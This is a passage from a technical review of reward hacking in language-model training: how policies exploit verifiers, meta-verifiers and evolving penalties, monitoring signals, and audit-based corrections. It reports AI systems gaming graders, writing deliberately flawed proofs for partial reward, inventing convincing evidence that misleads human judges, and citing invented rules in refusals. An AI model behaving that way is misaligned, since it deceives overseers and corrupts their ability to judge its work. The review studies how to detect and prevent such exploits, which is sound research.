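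The table shows the change in F1, averaged over correct and wrong solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the verifier worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and critic | Verifier | Task | Change in F1 from the critic | Verifier did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
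| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the verifier at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the verifier tested the critic's objections. The share of wrong solutions the verifier accepted then fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the verifier, and the verifier tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. The first result in the table shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

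All five solvers were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the gap between the two abilities did not predict whether a critic would help. Rebuttals made no difference, which matches what Kenton and colleagues found with their normal verifier.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update that added mathematics, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the verifier. This is hard to reconcile with Kenton and colleagues' study, where the weakened verifier gained the most from extra debate. But that verifier was a fairly capable model with its reasoning switched off, and it may still have been able to check a specific objection.

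On a question with no known answer, checking an objection can be as hard as judging the response. If a critic objects that advice about a feverish baby leaves out a danger sign, the verifier can check that the sign is missing, but judging whether it matters takes medical knowledge. If the verifier can't tell real danger signs from invented ones, a critic that invents them would get as much reward as one that doesn't. Kenton and colleagues accept that their critic may lie, because they keep only the solver's answer. But if the verifier accepts false objections, the solver learns to write answers that address them.

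### Teaching a verifier to grade proofs

A trained critic does not fix the verifier's own weaknesses. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, and retrained the verifier between rounds of policy training so that it could keep up with the model.

They collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, had a model write some, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then predict the grade. If it predicted $s'$ and the mathematician had given $s$, it earned

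$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier could exploit this reward. If a proof deserved 0, a verifier that gave it 0 earned full marks even if the error it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the errors in an analysis are real and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward became

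$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form. An invented error now earns nothing if the meta-verifier spots it, even when the grade is right.

The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that gave those scores had also been used to train the verifier, so some of the rise could come from the meta-verifier's mistakes.

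The policy then trained on the verifier's grades. It also had to assess its own proof, and the quality of this assessment made up 24% of its reward. The table shows the case where the verifier grades the proof correctly and the meta-verifier gives full marks to every accurate self-assessment.

| Policy's proof | Policy's assessment of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Finds no errors | 1.00 |
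| Sound with a small gap | Identifies the gap | 0.62 |
| Fatal error | Identifies the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Finds no errors | 0 |

The policy therefore gets a higher reward for reporting an error than for leaving it unreported, and a still higher reward for fixing it. Without this training, it tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

On problems the policy can't solve, mixing the two skills could lead it to write an obviously broken proof, identify the error and earn a reward of 0.24 every time. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a similar collapse when one model learns both to write programs and to check them. If the checker trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model can end up writing empty ones, which are easy to mark as wrong. *$V_1$* avoids this by training the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program, which requires knowing which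 programs are correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the higher reward for a sound proof discourages deliberately broken ones, but only on problems where the policy sometimes finds a sound proof.

### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler, and grading its proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with extra verification:

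1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports an error, the meta-verifier reviews it several times, and the error counts as real if most reviews confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass this review, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed error, the proof gets a 1.
5. The remaining proofs go to a mathematician or are left out.

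The method depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 32 independent analyses finds it is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%. The verifier can then learn from the new label to find such flaws in one attempt. Extra votes added little to the verifiers described earlier because a majority could outvote the one correct attempt. Here one attempt is enough to raise an objection, and the meta-verifier checks whether it is valid.

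Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

If the verifier never notices a flaw, analysing the proof 32 times won't find it, and the proof is labelled 1. The next verifier then learns from that false label to accept the flaw. The policy gets the highest reward for proofs in which the verifier finds nothing wrong, so training favours flaws the verifier misses over those it can see. Mathematicians have to check some of the proofs labelled 1 to find out whether this is happening.

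Experts did grade the model's best final proofs, and judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These scores required a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision. The policy had clearly learned real mathematics from a language model's grades. But Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison policy against the first verifier throughout, so the results don't show how much updating the verifier helped.

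### Using experts' work as the standard

Poems don't have fatal errors that a second model can confirm, so *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses poems by experts instead. One model learns both to write poems, as the policy, and to judge them, as the verifier. The verifier is given an expert's poem and one of the policy's, and has to pick out the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the verifier picks the wrong one.

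The verifier can also declare a tie, for which both roles earn part of the reward. If a tie is worth 0.55 to the verifier, it earns more on average by picking an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. Without this option, a verifier would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy would learn from noise.

With 7B models, GPT-5 preferred the trained policy's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained only to imitate the experts' poems. No human graded the poems, so this comparison is only as reliable as GPT-5's judgment. Mathematics was a firmer test because the researchers could check the final answers. The method scored 57.5% there, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative that used no answer checker and 66.2% for training with one.

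Cai and colleagues also kept old answers from the policy and mixed them into the verifier's training so that it could still recognise them. A verifier trained only on the latest answers may let the policy return to an old exploit. When they removed the old answers from training with a smaller model, accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest loss from removing any one component.

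The expert's answer is always the right choice, which keeps the verifier from drifting but also limits how far the policy can improve. A policy that writes a better poem than the expert gains only if the verifier mistakes it for the expert's or declares a tie. The verifier can also succeed by spotting superficial signs of machine writing, which teaches the policy to remove those signs. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a similar verifier with a reward for objectively correct results, so it doesn't rely on imitation alone. This nearly eliminated cheating on a simple test, but it needs a task whose results someone can check.

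### Penalising exploits as they appear

Another approach keeps the original reward and adds penalties during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this on clinical counselling and creative writing. Their main reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could add one penalty each time, and a smaller language model checked every response against the current list. The reward was

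$$R = R_{\text{preference}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The system dropped a penalty once no sampled response triggered it. Evolving rubrics, such as those in DR Tulu and *EvoRS* (2026), adapt to the policy in a similar way, but this system's changing criteria can only reduce the reward.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
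| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. One such response does no harm, so a verifier that grades responses one at a time has no reason to mark it down. The model that proposed penalties could detect the pattern because it read many responses together.

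For counselling, the model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, which could have favoured the policy trained with those penalties. The policy kept its advantage when another model, Kimi K3, did the grading. But no counsellor or reader judged the results, so the evidence that the counselling and stories improved comes only from language models' grades.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model would remove the need for penalties. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000, each with a known exploit in the worse response. Accuracy on a fixed test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. One update therefore gave no lasting protection, and a developer would have to keep finding new exploits and retraining.

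### Where new corrections come from

Updating a verifier helps only if the update adds information the verifier lacked. *RLVP* (2026) tested a policy that graded itself for rule violations. The policy caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time, and it learned nothing when trained on its own grades. A simple program applying the same rule worked as the reward in every run. Letting the grader learn along with the policy did not help, since a frozen copy failed in the same way.

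Robots can get new information from the physical world. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a project that updated a reward model between rounds of training on two tasks with a real robot arm. Success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on the other, 8 to 12 percentage points more than with a fixed reward model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* lacks a direct comparison like this between an updated and a fixed grader, though success at moving an object is far easier to observe than the quality of advice.

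*VeriFine* (2026), which trains a policy to reason about driving, uses human experts to help correct its verifier. When the policy stops improving, an AI agent looks for errors in the verifier's grades, edits its rubric and asks the experts to settle disagreements. According to the survey, the correlation between the verifier's scores and experts' ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85 after these revisions. With the same amount of training, the policy reached a reasoning score of 83 with the revisions and 68 without them. The final policy also planned the most accurate driving paths of the policies compared, although no reward depended on the paths. This makes it less likely that the higher reasoning score came only from exploiting the verifier.

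Asking experts only about responses the models disagree on makes good use of their time, and training a model to give medical advice could work the same way. But if every model involved approves of bad advice about a feverish baby, no doctor sees it. The experts would also need to grade some responses that the models all approve of.

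## Detecting exploitation without correct answers

Doctors can't read every response that the models approve of, and the reward doesn't show when training has gone on too long, so a developer needs other signs. In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training verifier's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint. This was true even with the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, where the panel's score had already peaked, so a developer who kept the policy with the highest reward would have kept one from after that peak.

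### Why the reward can't show the decline

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which a policy gets worse while its reward rises. They assume a verifier that accepts or rejects and never rejects a correct response. If $p$ is the share of responses it accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. This falls when

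$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted ones are wrong. In the made-up runs below, the reward rises by the same amount, but only one policy improves.

| | Accepted ($p$) | Wrong among accepted ($q$) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
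| Before training | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Run A | 70% | 35% | 45.5% |
| Run B | 70% | 45% | 38.5% |

The share of wrong responses among the accepted ones grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

Each $s$ is the direction in which moving the policy's parameters makes one kind of response more likely, either correct responses ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) or rejected responses ($N$). The first term is positive if favouring correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so training favours accepted errors more strongly when they are already common. In simulations, correctness rose along with the reward when $q$ started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

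Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor using only the training record can be guaranteed to detect when the verifier accepts wrong responses, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict and parameter. Two versions of the same run could have identical verdicts even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The updates and the record would then be identical too, so any alarm based on that record must go off equally often in both.

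Preventing exploitation is hard for the same reason. Some of the responses a grader accepts are correct and some are wrong. If the two swapped places, an update that had made the wrong ones rarer would now make the correct ones rarer. A KL penalty depends only on the policy and its starting point, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses.

The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible task, but a monitor may still work on a particular one. A developer who reads the responses also knows things that the proof leaves out, such as the fact that a punctuation mark is not a solution. The record can show that the policy's behaviour has changed, but not whether it has become worse. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses became 4.1 times longer with the weak verifier and 2.8 times longer with the strong one, yet the panel's score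 clearly stalled only with the weak one.

### Four substitutes for the truth

Developers therefore need information from outside the training run.

| Substitute | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task with hidden answers | True accuracy, but on another task | The real task may allow different exploits |
| Stronger verifier | A better model's opinion of the real task | It may share the training verifier's errors |
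| Mixed panel | The opinions of several models | All of its members may make the same mistake |
| Human experts | People's opinion of the real task | Experts run short of time, disagree, and sometimes believe a convincing error |

In Zhou's self-play experiment, hidden answers revealed that the policy had become convincing without becoming accurate. A developer could mix problems with hidden answers into a medical training run and check whether the verifier begins to accept wrong answers to them. This might catch a habit that persuades the verifier on any subject, such as sounding confident, but it would miss one that works only on medical questions, such as adding safety disclaimers.

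A stronger verifier grades the real task, but one such verifier, gpt-oss-120b, gave top marks to refusals that cited invented rules. A rise in the verifier's scores is therefore weak evidence of improvement, while a fall is usually better evidence of a problem, at least when the reward is still rising.

Adding more models to a panel makes it less dependent on any one of them, but their agreement can overstate their accuracy. In the three-model panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. Against labels from medical and science experts, the members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on an F1 measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The two comparisons use different measures and responses, and human experts agree with each other about as often as the members agree with them, so the gap is not all error. Requiring all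 three members to agree gave a score of about 80, no better than a single member.

### When people do the grading

Wrong answers can become more convincing to people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments. They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Models trained on human judgments supplied the reward for the story answers. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

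People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
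| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models' true accuracy barely improved. They invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

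A later attempt to reproduce one of the story experiments weakens this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut each story to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened stories. The reward model received none of the story. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and in their reproduction it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

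When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer policy, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation disappeared. The exploitation also disappeared when they kept the newer policy but cut the story again, although accuracy then stayed near chance, so missing text was not the only cause. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

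Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that people with little time can't check a long text either, so withholding the story from the reward model was realistic. This fairly describes some human grading but doesn't explain why the policy had to answer without the story. The original result is weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but better evidence that people with a few minutes per answer grade poorly when a policy has little chance of being right, as Zhou's policy did when it became convincing.

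### A signal in the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to monitor training without a second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then removed the rubric and measured how likely the same policy was to write those responses without it. The *self-internalization gap* is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\right]$$

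where $\ell(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $o$. If it is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without, the gap is −0.3, and each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. If the policy starts to learn ways of fooling the verifier instead, its ordinary responses should stop moving towards the rubric-guided ones.

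In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Both tend to rise for much of a run, so some correlation was likely anyway. The timing is more convincing, because the two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. With larger policies trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the peaks coincided at 14 billion parameters and were 75 steps apart at 32 billion.

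In these GPT-4o-mini runs on medical prompts, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the reward's peak. Both losses are small because the panel's score fell slowly after its peak.

This method needs rubric-guided responses to stay good throughout training, and they did in the two runs where Mahmoud and colleagues checked. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric, well above anything the trained policy achieved without it. A weaker policy might not be able to follow the rubric. In a longer run, the rubric-guided responses might also get worse, which could close the gap.

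The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the gap kept closing until near the end, although panel members who judged without the rubric preferred the starting model. A developer who relied on the gap would have continued training. The evidence comes from one run per setting, all with Qwen2.5 policies, and the method has no obvious equivalent for grading a story without a rubric. The method doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because it makes the extra assumption that the rubric describes good responses.

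### Correcting the update with audits

Instead of only deciding when to stop, developers can use a few correctness labels to change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues call such a label an *audit*. It reveals whether a response that the verifier accepted is correct. From the audits, they estimate $h$, the direction in which the policy's parameters would move to make accepted errors more common. Moving the opposite way reduces errors, but it can also make correct responses rarer, because both depend on the same parameters. The correction therefore leaves out the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the direction that raises the reward:

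$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For a small step, this correction doesn't change the share of responses that the verifier accepts. If accepted errors become rarer by some amount, correct responses must therefore become more common by the same amount. When developers audit only one accepted response in four, chosen at random, each error they find counts four times.

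Moya and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Training lasted 20 rounds, with 16 responses in each, and the results are averages over five runs.

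| Training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted response | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| GRPO, auditing one in four | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

Subtracting $h$ without removing the part along $g$ worked about as well by the end, reaching 96.1% with one in four audited, but correctness improved more slowly.

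The task suited the method because the policy already wrote correct answers almost a third of the time, one kind of error was very common, and the labels were perfect. Rare errors are harder to correct. If one accepted response in 1,000 contained dangerous advice, 72 random audits would have only a 7% chance of including such a response. Auditing responses with suspicious patterns more often would help, and an exposure test before training could identify some of those patterns. The estimate stays unbiased if every response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited.

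### Who could supply the labels

Physicians are the obvious auditors for medical advice. If a verifier accepts half of the 320,000 responses generated in one pass through 20,000 prompts, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses at five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours.

Detecting exploitation takes far fewer labels than correcting it. If physicians checked 100 randomly chosen responses that the grader had accepted from each of two checkpoints, a developer could detect a rise in the share of wrong responses from 20% to 40%. Checking all 200 would take the physicians about 17 hours.

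The correction assumes that every response has one true label. Physicians' labels should be close to the true ones for clear failures, such as recommending aspirin for a baby, but not for borderline responses. Physicians also need enough time and information to avoid being misled by the same features that misled the verifier. For questions about real cases, the later medical record could help.

A stronger model with a search engine could provide many more labels, but it would be another verifier, and the correction can't remove errors that both verifiers share.

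### Why a fixed test predicts so little

Choosing a verifier that does well on a benchmark may not remove the need for this work, because the policy's responses change during training and its errors may become harder to catch. Similarly, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's.

The verifier's overall accuracy can improve even as it accepts a larger share of errors. Suppose it accepts 98% of correct responses from both models. If the weak model is right half the time, the verifier's accuracy is 83%. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, the verifier's accuracy is about 90%, even though it accepts most of that model's errors. Gupta and Joshi found no study that directly measured how often a policy produces errors it can exploit in reinforcement learning. Wang's pairings come close, since the verifiers accepted a growing share of wrong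 answers during training.

A verifier's measured accuracy also depends on the test examples. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter, so a test of mostly easy problems would hide this weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a verifier tuned on a small set of labelled examples from 15 software projects. It agreed with the human labels 80% of the time on those projects, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

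Deliberate attacks can expose flaws that an accuracy test misses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that when verifiers of mathematical answers wrote out their verdicts, they were easy to fool, even if they were larger models or had been fine-tuned for verification. A verifier trained only to classify answers was harder to fool, both under attack and in a training run. Attacks also revealed some flaws that training runs did not, so a run without exploitation doesn't establish that a verifier is safe to use with a stronger policy.

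### From mathematics to matters of taste

Most of the controlled experiments used problems with one right answer. The same basic mechanism should apply to other tasks, because GRPO reinforces any feature that a verifier overrates, such as one that makes a sum look finished or a story look literary. Quality rose and then fell in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and in the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, but language models judged the quality in both cases, so the evidence is less direct than in mathematics.

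The numbers are less likely to carry over. A story can get better by small degrees, so a policy may improve for longer before exploitation takes over. But a verifier can overrate many more features of a story than of a sum, and nobody can catch the mistake by redoing the calculation.

Exploitation may also mean something different when quality is a matter of taste. Moving readers is much of a story's purpose, whereas convincing a grader doesn't make a wrong sum correct. If readers supplied the reward, a model that learned to please them could simply be getting better at writing stories. But a language model's preferences can differ from readers' preferences, and readers who enjoy one story may tire of the tenth in the same style.

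The proof by Moya and colleagues compares two hypothetical sets of labels that disagree about which accepted responses are good. When the responses are fiction, two groups of readers may really hold those opposite views, and no expert can decide between them. Medical advice involves both facts and judgment. Aspirin is dangerous for babies regardless of who grades the answer, but good doctors can differ over how much to reassure a worried parent. The findings from mathematics apply most directly to the factual questions.

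Developers could still detect some declines in quality without settling such disagreements. They could ask groups of readers with different tastes to compare stories from early and late in training, without saying which are which. If every group prefers the early stories, the policy has got worse by every group's standards. If the groups split, training has moved the policy towards one group's taste, and whether that counts as exploitation depends on who the stories are for.
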